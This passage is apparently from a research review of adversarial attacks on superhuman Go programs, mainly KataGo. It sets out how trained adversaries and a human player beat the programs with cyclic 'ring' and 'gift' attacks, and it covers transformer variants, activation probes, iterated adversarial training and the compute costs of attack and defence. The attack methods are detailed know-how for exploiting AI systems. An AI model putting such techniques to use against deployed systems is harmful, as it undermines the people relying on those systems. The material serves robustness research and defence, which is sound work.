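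The rule does make more specific predictions. If the network counts liberties repeatedly, adding one real liberty should make a ring look much safer to the network but have a smaller effect on an open chain. Researchers could also try to read the partial counts from successive layers and check whether they grow past the true number.

The simplest version of the rule doesn't quite fit KataGo, which receives some liberty counts directly as input and so shouldn't always need to work them out. KataGo could still overrate a ring if its broader judgement of strength relies on the shortcut, but then "it can't count liberties" is too simple a description.

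KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing, as in the game that Wang and colleagues' expert analysed move by move. The gap should stop the count, but the expert suspects that the network treats such a group as a ring anyway, perhaps because one more move would complete it. Without search, KataGo also lost large groups that weren't rings to an early version of the adversary. Its trouble with large groups therefore isn't limited to rings, even if rings are the shape it still misjudges when it searches deeply.

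### Are convolutional networks to blame?

The other programs known to share KataGo's weakness also use convolutional networks, though this is only probable for FineArt and Golaxy, two closed Chinese programs. If the shortcut comes from passing information point by point, a different type of network might avoid it. In early 2023 Wu said he had no idea whether it would, and that nobody he knew had tried one.

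Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, keeping the inputs and output layers. A vision transformer divides the board into patches, here two points by two, and in every layer each patch can take in information from any other patch, however far away.

The transformer learned entirely from its own self-play games, because it might have picked up the blind spot from games by existing programs. Training began with a network of 4 layers, moved to 8 and finished with 16, and each larger network started on the games its predecessors had played. The final version had 29 million weights, compared with 47 million in the 2022 KataGo network, and the whole run took 563 GPU-days.

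The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed far more search to play well. Tseng and colleagues estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the human record of 3,877. With 65,536 visits it passed that record, at an estimated 3,974. KataGo passes the best humans at about 128 visits.

They checked the estimate against human players. With 65,536 visits per move, the program played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and rose as high as ninth place on the server. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three more games against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan, by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4 dan, after going wrong in the flying dagger, a complicated opening. KataGo's developers had given KataGo extra training on this and other complicated openings, but the transformer had none. In a second game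 Li agreed to avoid the flying dagger, and the program won by 4 points.

#### The attacks on the transformer

The original cyclic adversary had never played against a transformer, but it won 2.5 per cent of its games against one using 512 visits. Ordinary skill can't explain these wins, or its few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. In four sample wins on the project page, its margin was between 86.5 and 130.5 points.

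Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, for 409 GPU-days. They started with a victim that didn't search and raised its search in stages to at most 2,048 visits. The retrained adversary won 78 per cent of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, about 32 times the most search it had faced in training.

The retrained adversary still captures rings, but in its own style, tending to make small groups inside the ring and fill the board until little open space remains. In one sample game, the adversary formed its inner group by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. Seven moves later the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally save the ring. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built a new inner group, and by move 283 the ring was lost.

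Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. He gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so the transformer would have to detect the danger early to save its ring. By move 208 it was too late, and the transformer resigned after 244 moves.

To check whether the retrained adversary had found a flaw that only transformers have, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network in the same way as the transformer, for 121 GPU-days. This network was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer but had a fifth as many weights. The retrained adversary also beat it easily, despite having trained against the transformer.

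The control network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues take this as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength. But both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering.

#### What the experiment rules out

The result shows that the flaw isn't limited to convolutional networks, but it is weaker evidence against Wu's broader idea. Attention, the mechanism by which patches exchange information, lets a transformer compare distant stones directly, but the network still has to work out which stones are connected. Like a convolutional network, it could learn an easier rule that works on nearly every group and fails on rings. The transformer also shared KataGo's inputs, output layers and training method, so the experiment can't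 rule out any of these as a cause.

The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to judge a large ring correctly, so Tseng and colleagues tested it on smaller boards, where rings have to be smaller and should take less computation to follow. If depth were the problem, the transformer should have done better there than convolutional networks do. But the retrained adversary still often beat it on 13×13 boards, and KataGo's vulnerability began at 12×12. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position by hand on an 11×11 board, and the transformer misjudged it badly even with 512 visits.

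This makes it unlikely that a few more layers would help, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. They trained their transformer in a single run, with only about 3 per cent of the computation they estimate was used to train the 2022 KataGo network, so the experiment doesn't show how a transformer would perform after training on KataGo's scale.

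T.-L. Wu and colleagues (2024; not the Wu who created KataGo) tested a hybrid of the two network types at about the same time. The hybrid beat a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and did better on ring positions from the original attack, but it still misjudged some of them. It learned from games played by humans and convolutional programs, and nobody had tested its strength against established players. The results suggest that network design can reduce the error without removing it.

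### Do self-play games contain too few rings?

Convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is another likely one, though they say the weakness might be common to deep learning in general. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one in a thousand games.

If that estimate holds for the 57 million games used to train the 2022 KataGo network, at most about 57,000 of them contained such a ring. Those examples are spread across many different situations, since the ring may have an eye or none, the group inside may be alive or dead, and either side may have more liberties.

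In many of these games, the network's shortcut also happens to give the right answer, so training does not correct it. lightvector points out that a group in a ring is often alive anyway. One reason is that a false eye can help keep it alive. A false eye looks like an eye, but its owner normally has to fill it eventually to keep the surrounding stones connected. In a ring, those stones also connect the long way round, so the owner may never have to fill it. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon.

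The best evidence that rings were scarce in KataGo's training is how quickly its judgement of them changed once Wu added them. Only a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games started from the added positions. If rings had already been that common, adding them should have made less difference. The network could evidently learn to judge at least some ring positions, although some types seemed harder than others and later attacks still succeeded.

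But rings are rare in human games too. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. A network that learned only from human games would therefore have just as few examples. The hybrid network learned partly from human games and not from self-play, and it still misjudged rings. This weakens the argument that self-play in particular is to blame, though the hybrid also studied games by convolutional programs and could have picked up the error from them.

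Human players can correct this error because good players would learn to set the trap if their opponents kept falling for it, and cyclic groups would then become more common in their games. In self-play both sides share the error, so the trap must first be discovered by chance, and the network's evaluation makes the moves that lead to it less likely to be played.

A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the network's design and self-play could both be at fault. If the network can't recognise rings in general, it might learn to avoid them in one corner, fall for the same trap in another, forget the first lesson while learning the second, and repeat this cycle indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues later saw little sign of such forgetting when they trained KataGo against a series of adversaries, since each new version still beat the earlier attackers. However, KataGo's training data included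 games from all earlier rounds, which would help prevent forgetting.

#### How to separate the explanations

Comparing existing programs won't show why they misjudge cyclic groups, because most share a training method and have similar networks. A better test would train several copies of one network from scratch by self-play, with a different share of each copy's games starting from positions that contain cyclic groups. If the main cause is that such positions are rare in training, errors on new types of cyclic group should fall steadily as the share rises. If errors fall only on the types used in training, the network is probably memorising cases without learning the general rule, and more of the same data would be an inefficient remedy.

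A player in the same forum thread as lightvector's explanation suggested training KataGo on toroidal Go, a variant in which each edge of the board joins the opposite edge. Cyclic groups are more common on such a board, so a program would meet them in normal self-play, without a human choosing the positions. If it learned to judge them correctly, self-play would be an adequate training method, and the shortage of cyclic groups would come from the ordinary board. If it still misjudged them, the cause would have to be something other than scarcity.

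To test self-play separately, researchers would need to change the opponents but keep the same network. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that train against a whole population of strategies, or that aim directly at an equilibrium, as DeepMind's DeepNash did for the board game Stratego. They think such methods might discover the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness, but they didn't test this in Go.

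### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo's network by comparing its activations, the numbers each layer produces for a given position. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. A channel might respond to a particular pattern, but its meaning is usually hard to work out.

Researchers compared three pairs of almost identical positions, where only one position in each pair had a complete ring. One pair was built by hand, one came from a game a researcher had played against KataGo, and one was based on a game by the adversary. The ring was dead in the first two pairs but alive in the third, where KataGo really was winning.

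The change was as small as possible. In the pair from the researcher's game, for instance, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but altered the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves. KataGo evaluated all these positions without search, so any difference in its evaluations came from the network alone.

At layer 26 of roughly 40, two or three channels differed sharply across the whole board between the ring and the broken ring. Earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels differed in all three pairs, though less when the ring was alive. As a check, the researchers made a similar small change to a position in which the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

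They then compared nine KataGo networks from successive stages of training, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. On the ring from the researcher's game, the newest network differed from the 2022 network in the same layer-26 channels, so adversarial training had changed the network's response in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

#### Why this doesn't find the cause

KataGo's error may start in a layer before these channels. Activations pass from layer to layer, so a channel at layer 26 could be carrying the result of an earlier miscount.

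The comparison of networks supports the same conclusion. The networks with adversarial training were close to the 2022 network up to about layer 11, then gradually diverged. By around layer 21, five layers before the channels that stood out, they differed strongly. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the layer-26 channels may not be the root cause, only the part of the network that the problem affects most.

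A simpler explanation is that the channels track who is winning. KataGo's evaluation changes dramatically when the ring breaks, so any such channel should change too, whatever caused the error. Consistent with this, the channels change across the whole board, not just around the ring, and their sign depends on whose turn it is, as it would for a signal about the current player's chances. The check with the broken ring can't rule this out, because KataGo's evaluation would not be expected to change there. A better control would use pairs of positions without rings that differ by one stone but have different winners.

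To find the cause, researchers would have to change the activations and see how this affects KataGo's evaluation. They could run the network on the ring position, replace the values in the layer-26 channels with those from the broken ring, and let the remaining layers finish. If the evaluation became correct, the error would have to pass through those channels. Repeating the replacement at earlier layers, for a few stones at a time, could then show where the network first treats the two positions differently in a way that affects its evaluation.

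Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of intervention on the channels, but their study only compares activations. Work on other Go networks hadn't answered the question by early 2023 either. A researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network commented on the LessWrong post that a group looking at a related liberty-counting problem had made little progress. The researcher thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works.

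## Did adversarial training remove the weakness?

David Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022, before anyone had worked out why the network misjudges rings. He could do so because adversarial training requires only examples of the attack. The training soon protected KataGo from the original cyclic adversary. But whenever researchers trained an adversary against an improved network, the new adversary won a large share of its games, usually by capturing a ring.

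How well the defence works therefore depends on whether the attacker can respond to it. A fixed attack stays the same once the defence is in place, while an adaptive attack is trained against the defended program. Adaptive attacks are the better test, because anyone can download KataGo and look for new weaknesses.

### KataGo's own defence

Wu wrote a set of positions based on the original adversary's strategy and started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from them. The ring is already in danger when these games start, so search has a good chance of finding the capture, and the network learns from the result that the ring wasn't safe. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu added more positions as Go players found other arrangements of rings, and the share of games started from them grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

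By May 2023 the original adversary rarely beat KataGo. It had won every game against the 2022 network playing without search, but *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the May 2023 network, also without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games. When KataGo searched with only 32 visits per move, it lost none of 50 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the original adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days to beat the May 2023 network. It won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but now usually in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

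Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with two later networks. For each, the table shows the results of the ring adversary trained to beat it.

| KataGo network | Time training on rings | Extra training for the adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% at 4,096 visits |
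| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

The rising win rates don't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat. The adversaries for the last two networks were both trained starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, so they could already beat a defended KataGo. Their training also differed. At 65,536 visits, the adversary that beat the May 2024 network won 35 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network, while the adversary trained specifically against that network won 27 per cent. Some of the December network's apparent resistance was therefore due to the weakness of the adversary trained against it.

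The defence did limit attackers' options. The adversary trained against the December network built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training left fewer attacks that worked, so the adversary had to be more precise.

In February 2024, after the researchers told him about their new attacks, Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training. This worked faster than it had with the original attack. By May the adversary that had won 65 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits was winning 3 per cent. But 293 GPU-days were then enough to train the adversary in the last row of the table, which makes larger, oblong rings. The researchers stopped training it while its win rate was still rising, because training against deeper search had come to require a lot of compute.

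### The gift attack

One of the attacks that Wu trained against in February 2024 didn't use rings. Tseng and colleagues had continued training an early version of the original adversary, saved before it settled on rings, hoping that it would explore more. After 1,697 more GPU-days, the new adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. That network surpasses the best humans at about 64 visits. The researchers call the method the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones.

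In the invented example below, KataGo plays Black (X), the adversary plays White (O), and it is Black's turn.

```
6  X  X  X  .  .
5  O  O  X  .  .
4  .  O  X  .  .
3  O  O  X  .  .
2  O  O  X  .  .
1  .  X  .  X  .
   A  B  C  D  E
```

White's group has one eye, at A4, and one other liberty, at A1, so it is dead. If White plays A1, Black plays A4 and captures everything. Black can leave the group alone or play C1 to be sure of killing it. The attack works if Black makes the following mistake.

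1. Black plays A1. The stones on A1 and B1 now form a group with a single liberty, at C1.
2. White plays C1 and captures both stones.
3. Black wants to play B1, which would capture the white stone on C1. But the board would then look exactly as it does in the diagram, so the superko rule forbids the move.
4. Black has to play elsewhere. White plays B1, which makes A1 a second eye, and the dead group is now alive.

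Go players call this "sending two, returning one". Without superko, Black would retake the stone and restore the earlier position, so the sacrifice would still gain nothing. The mistake is stranger because KataGo had trained with superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko makes illegal.

As in an ordinary ko, KataGo, as Black, could still retake after making a threat elsewhere that White must answer, so the attacker has to leave it few ko threats.

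*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' site, describes a game in which the adversary did this twice. By move 24, KataGo rated its chance of winning at 98 per cent. Around moves 117 and 127, the adversary played into KataGo's territory with stones that should eventually have died. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made one eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would be fatal. KataGo offered two stones there again at move 344, and the adversary captured them at 345. Superko blocked the recapture, and the adversary's group had its second eye at 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but the same thing happened on the left side from move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

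The gift attack is weaker than the ring attacks in some ways. Its win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits, because the loss is only a few moves away and search can find it. The adversary also won no games against the 2022 KataGo network, even when that network used four visits. Adversarial training probably didn't create the flaw, though, since Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the adversary's positions too. The adversary had learned to set up the trap against one particular network. After Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

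### People against the defended networks

Pelrine had already beaten undefended programs by hand. He learned each of these attacks from the game records and tried them on the December 2023 network, without computer help during the games.

| Attack | Date | KataGo's visits when he won | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | March 2024 | 1 (no search) | several at 256 and 512 visits |
| Ring, copied from the adversary for the December 2023 network | May 2024 | 512 | over 20 |
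| Ring, copied from the adversary for the May 2024 network | July 2024 | 4,096 | 2 |

He could easily make KataGo offer a gift when it didn't search, but he struggled to keep the score close enough for the gift to decide the game. At higher visits he could still set up the shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the gift. The researchers think the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that area enough to find what follows. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those, and if there aren't, it searches the gift more and finds the danger. The adversary can apparently balance these conditions better than a person can.

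The second attack took Pelrine the longest. In his failed attempts KataGo kept responding to the danger in time, so he disguised the final threat. At move 277 he threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring while filling one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail at 279. It was still well ahead and could have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere at 280 and lost the ring. The researchers later gave KataGo 4,096 visits at the critical point, and it still chose the wrong move.

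The large ring was easier. Pelrine gave his surrounding stones plenty of liberties, as he did against the transformer, and won on his third try. KataGo could have saved itself as late as move 232 by forcing a standoff between its ring and one of his groups, but it didn't, and he captured the ring at move 253.

These are a handful of games by one strong player who had studied the attacks closely, so they don't give a win rate. But they show that after a year of adversarial training, a human could still beat KataGo with the cyclic attack, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human in ordinary play.

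### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer mainly wanted a strong program for ordinary Go, so he had reason to be cautious with adversarial training, and only a tiny fraction of KataGo's training games started from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more aggressive version called iterated adversarial training. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved network.

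The network played its training games directly against the adversary, so nobody had to choose positions by hand. These were 18 per cent of its games, and the rest were self-play. The researchers wanted about a tenth of the training data to come from the attacks. A self-play game produces twice as much data, because the network learns from the moves of both sides, whereas it learns only from its own moves against the adversary. The share of data from self-play is therefore:

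$$\frac{2 \times 0.82}{2 \times 0.82 + 0.18} \approx 0.90$$

They had tried other mixtures first. With 80 per cent or less self-play data, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go. With 95 per cent or more, it was slower to learn to resist the adversary.

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | What the new adversary did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | put a small living group inside a ring that had an eye |
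| 2 | 16 | 439 | made the inner group very large |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | moved the ring towards the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | took territory first and let KataGo cut off the inner group |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | did the same with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | changed little |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | built up to three kos into the inner group |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | used mostly one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | made a small diamond-shaped inner group |
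| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

In every round, the network using 256 visits quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100 per cent, though, which is odd given how badly the adversary plays. With very little search, it stayed vulnerable throughout.

All nine adversaries captured rings. A person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against all of them, because the remedy is always to capture the inner group in time, whatever its shape. But the network had to learn to defend against each variation almost from scratch.

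The earlier rounds of adversarial training generalised poorly to the last adversary. It won 59 per cent of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, although it had trained against no more than 512 visits. The network was never trained against this adversary, and one more round might well have stopped it, as earlier rounds had stopped the others.

The network was still vulnerable in the middle rounds, although the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly even against modest search. The ninth adversary beat the networks from all of those rounds, even at 4,096 visits. The researchers think the weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack they found that partly worked. They also trained two of these adversaries only briefly, to save computation. It isn't clear how much the network gained from practising against such weak attackers.

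### A new attacker from outside the loop

The ninth adversary descended from eight others that had trained against every intermediate network. An outside attacker would not have this advantage, because they would see only the final network. To imitate such an attacker, Tseng and colleagues took the early, ring-free version of the original adversary and trained it against the final network alone.

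The adversary found the ring attack again, in a more complicated form. It leads KataGo to build a ring that contains bamboo joints, where two pairs of stones face each other across a two-point gap. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can play on the other. The adversary scatters many stones that KataGo could capture on its next move, surrounds the ring, and threatens to split a joint. KataGo makes the natural connecting move, which uses up a liberty the ring needed, and the adversary captures the ring. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the scattered stones instead.

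This adversary is one of the two mentioned earlier that fail against deep search. The other continued training from the finished original and began its games by passing several times. They won 81 and 91 per cent of their games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096.

The network was still vulnerable at 4,096 visits, where the ninth adversary won most of its games. The new adversaries might also have improved with more training, though the researchers couldn't predict whether they would. The original adversary had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat deeper search, so a plateau doesn't prove that an attack has reached its limit.

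The researchers also checked whether the new adversaries had won because they searched more than their opponent, using 600 visits against its 512. With no search, the bamboo-joint adversary still won 13 per cent of its games. At 64 visits, the two new adversaries and the gift adversary won between 55 and 91 per cent. Most of their success therefore came from exploiting KataGo's errors.

### What attack and defence cost

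Tseng and colleagues give two comparisons of computation that seem to contradict each other. An attack took only 5 to 26 per cent of the computation that went into the network it beat, but over the nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences.

Both are right because they count the defended network's training differently. Most of that training taught it to play Go, long before anyone tried to defend it.

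| What went into the final network | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Training the 2022 KataGo network | 21,681 |
| Training the original adversary | 2,223 |
| Training the adversaries of rounds 1 to 8 | 4,109 |
| Nine rounds of defence | 282 |
| Total | about 28,300 |

Training the ninth adversary and all its ancestors took 7,337 GPU-days, with 2,223 for the original adversary and 5,114 for the nine rounds. That total is 26 per cent of 28,300 GPU-days. The bamboo-joint adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, or 5 per cent. Within the loop, though, attack took 5,114 GPU-days and defence took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

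The 26 per cent figure also depends on what is counted. The network's total includes the computation used to train the adversaries it practised against. Without that, the ninth adversary used about 33 per cent as much computation as the network. Some of the computation was also avoidable. The researchers think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in round 4 alone by starting the adversary against a weaker opponent sooner.

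A real attacker could also start from a published adversary, which would take little additional compute. Turning the original adversary into the one that opens by passing took 211 GPU-days, which is less than 1 per cent of the network's total and less than the 282 used for defence, although the resulting attack fails against deep search. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days on top of its predecessor.

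Repairing a known weakness takes a developer much less compute than finding the next one. A round of defence took 31 GPU-days on average, whereas a round of attack took 568. The developer also has to find every attack that works, while an attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacker has the advantage.

These compute figures are upper limits, because somebody may find a way to train an adversary with less. Training a program as strong as the target would take far more compute, and that program would win about half its games against the target without exploiting any weakness.

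### What counts as partial success

Tseng and colleagues use a demanding standard that they call human robustness. Suppose an observer with perfect knowledge of the game can let an ordinary human player choose some of KataGo's moves. If the human would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win, KataGo isn't human-robust. Every defended network fails this test, since an amateur would know to capture the inner group, refuse to give away two stones, or keep the ring's last liberties open.

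This is a reasonable goal for a program that is supposed to be better than people. But it treats a network that loses to every attack the same as one that loses to a few expensive attacks, so it can't measure progress. By other measures the defences achieved something:

- Known attacks mostly stopped working, at little cost.
- Attacks became harder to find. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, say that an adversary needed more computation to beat the defended networks than the undefended one.
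- Deep search became more useful. The original adversary won 82 per cent of its games against the undefended network at a million visits, while the best attack on the network from the nine rounds won 42 per cent at 65,536.

Iterated training may also have protected KataGo better than Wu's hand-picked positions did, though the evidence is indirect. The ninth adversary had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but it won 36 per cent of its games against that network at 4,096 visits. The adversary that had trained against the December network won only 5 per cent of its games against the network from the nine rounds of iterated training. However, the ninth adversary had trained for longer, and nobody has compared the two defences using equal computation and equally good attackers.

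The nine rounds also made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network beat the defended version trained from it in 66 per cent of games, a gap of about 107 Elo points. That is a small loss for a program more than a thousand points above the best human, but it helps explain why a developer who wants the strongest possible program would use less adversarial training.

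### KataGo's networks since May 2024

No one appears to have published a test of an adversary trained against a KataGo network released after May 2024. Tseng and colleagues chose the May 2024 network because it was the last of its size. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, and attacking one of these would have required them to rewrite part of their software.

Several stronger networks have appeared since. KataGo's training site lists one from March 2026, which a contributor called hzy trained with a new method and support from the company ZhiziGo. A larger one from April 2026 is now the strongest with a reliable rating. The site's update log doesn't mention adversarial tests. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they can't show whether a network is vulnerable to an outside attacker.

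The newer networks have probably had more practice with rings. Judging by the amount of self-play data listed on the site, the main training run's total since December 2022 is now about 2.3 times what it was in May 2024. If Wu kept the share of ring positions the same, a network trained on all of that data has seen more than twice as many of them as a network from May 2024. That should help against known kinds of ring, but the earlier networks also improved against known attacks and still lost to new ones.

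In a note on a very small network posted in April 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* page says that Go networks in general are weak in positions with very large groups or races to capture. This suggests the project still considered large groups a problem, though the note doesn't discuss deliberate attacks.

KataGo has also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it has a commercial interest and is describing ordinary play. Researchers have attacked only one transformer, in 2024, and it also lost to a retrained ring attack.

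The other recent result uses a fixed attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) is the published version of the study of a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It used 24 games from the original cyclic adversary, and the mixed network cut the "attack probability" from 70 per cent to 24 per cent. This is an improvement on those positions, but KataGo's May 2023 network had also nearly stopped the original adversary, and retraining brought the adversary's win rate back to 47 per cent. The mixed network would also need to be tested against a retrained adversary.

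Ke Jie's remarks in August 2026 don't settle the matter either, because he didn't name a network. The best guess is that current networks resist the published attacks but would lose to a newly trained attack, though nobody seems to have checked.

### Remedies that remain untried

Tseng and colleagues suggest several ways to do better, none of which they tested.

The nine rounds were slow because finding attacks took so long. If finding an attack had taken no more computation than an average round of defence, the computation used for nine rounds would have been enough for about 86. The network might then have seen enough variations to learn the general rule about rings. One possible way to find attacks faster is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes the numbers inside the network instead of searching for moves that cause the same error. Another is relaxed adversarial training,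 in which the attacker only has to describe a situation where the program would fail.

The approach is reasonable because defending against any known attack took little compute. But nobody knows how many variations of the attack exist, and after nine rounds there was no sign that they were running out. Changing the numbers inside the network could also produce errors that no legal sequence of moves would cause, so some of KataGo's training might go toward fixing problems that can't arise in a game.

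A developer could train a group of players instead of one program that plays itself. In a method called PSRO (policy-space response oracles), the computer works out the best mixture of its existing players, trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the group and repeats. Each new player has much the same role as the adversary that beat KataGo, so PSRO could find the cyclic attack and train against it even if no one knew about the attack beforehand.

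Training new players takes a lot of computation, because each one is in effect another attack, and attacks took hundreds of GPU-days each. A new player can also get stuck on a mediocre strategy during training, as happened midway through the nine rounds. A varied set of opponents doesn't guarantee robustness either. The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues beat in 2019 had trained against many old versions of their opponents, though those versions may have been too similar to help.

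The Stratego program DeepNash learned with a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues point out that Stratego's game tree is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's, so size alone shouldn't rule out the method for Go.

But the method is meant to stop self-play from cycling between strategies, which is mainly a risk in games with hidden information, such as Stratego. KataGo's trouble with rings seems to come from an error that both sides make in self-play, and a network trained to approach an equilibrium could still misjudge positions it rarely sees. Training KataGo's network this way and then attacking it would show whether the method helps, but reaching KataGo's strength first could take a lot of computation.

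The victims in these experiments were frozen, so they did not update during play. A program that kept training on its losses, or noticed that someone was repeating an odd strategy, would be harder to exploit repeatedly. Training compute favours this idea, since the network in round 1 stopped improving against the original adversary after only 14 GPU-days, while training that adversary had taken 2,223.

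Learning from opponents would work best for a program that people can reach only through a server. KataGo is free to download, so an attacker can train against a private copy and play the real program only once the attack is ready. The defender would still lose the first games. A person needs fewer attempts than a program does, as Pelrine showed when he won with a new ring attack on his third try. Learning from opponents also gives them some influence over the training, so someone could lose on purpose to train the program to play badly.

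## Does a stronger system become harder to exploit?

The attempts to protect KataGo all added something specific, such as a rule against early passing, deeper search or practice against attacks. Developers would have an easier job if a system became robust just by getting better at its ordinary task. Wang and colleagues concluded that capability isn't enough. But most of their evidence comes from one very strong network, so it can't show whether the problem shrinks as systems improve. To find out, researchers have to attack weaker and stronger systems in the same way and compare the results.

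People who expect stronger systems to hold up better may have any of three claims in mind:

- Capability alone brings robustness, without anyone working on it.
- Capability makes defences work better, so the same adversarial training protects a stronger system more.
- Capability raises the cost of attack, even if an attack still exists.

How often a system loses to a determined attacker and how much compute the attack takes need separate tests. A new system might lose as often as the old one did but take ten times as much compute to attack.

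### The same program at different strengths

Because KataGo's older networks are public, researchers can attack the same program at different strengths. Wang and colleagues looked closely at the 2022 KataGo network, which has 40 blocks of layers, and two older ones. The early network has 6 blocks and was trained on about 0.2 per cent as much data as the 2022 network. The mid-training network has 20 blocks and was trained on about 42 per cent as much.

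The mid-training network was already strong. It was the strongest KataGo network with 20 blocks, and it had trained on about three times as much data as an earlier network that Wang and colleagues rate as comparable to the one that narrowly beat ELF OpenGo. But without search, it lost every game to two programs that a human beginner would beat, one that plays random legal moves and one that plays randomly near the edge of the board.

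Early passing almost certainly caused these losses. When the researchers blocked it, neither program could beat the mid-training network. The network then lost only to Mirror Go, an old trick of copying the opponent's moves across the diagonal. Giving the network just four visits of search per move also made it much harder to beat.

The 2022 network did better on the same test. It lost to the edge-playing program in 45 per cent of its games as Black and almost none as White. Ordinary training had reduced an obvious weakness before anyone tried to fix it. This is the best evidence from Go that capability alone brings some robustness.

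The improvement nearly vanishes against an opponent trained to beat KataGo. When the 2022 network played without search, the pass adversary and the original cyclic adversary each beat it almost every time. The cyclic adversary also did well against the mid-training network. KataGo had become much better at avoiding the accidental failures that a random player exposes, but an adversary trained to find its weaknesses could still beat it.

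A larger network did no better. KataGo had a 60-block network in December 2022, just before ring positions were added to its training. Wang and colleagues thought networks of this size might be up to 150 Elo points stronger than the 2022 network. The original cyclic adversary won all 50 of its games against the 60-block network when that network used 200 visits per move, enough for superhuman play. This result puts the adversary's true win rate above about 93 per cent. Because the adversary also wins almost every game against the 2022 network, the test could have missed a small improvement in robustness but would have shown a large one.

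### Each network has its own weaknesses

A stronger network can be easier for some adversaries to beat. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the 2022 network and another against the weaker mid-training network, then played both adversaries against both networks. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained on, however much search the network used.

An adversary retrained to beat a new network also gets worse at beating the old one. The cyclic adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against the undefended 2022 network before it was retrained against the May 2023 network, and 56 per cent (212 of 380) afterwards. The retrained adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the May 2023 network, but only 13 per cent (51 of 400) against an 18-block KataGo network that had learned from the same pool of self-play games. Switching to a different network can therefore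 give some protection until someone trains an adversary against it.

Oddly, the early network resisted an attack that beat the much stronger networks. Around 220 million steps into its training, the adversary relied on giving up most of the board to trap one large group. The Go expert on the team thinks the early network often escaped because it kept making needless defensive moves when far ahead. Many captured loose stones around the group, even when moves elsewhere would have gained more points, and some happened to save the group.

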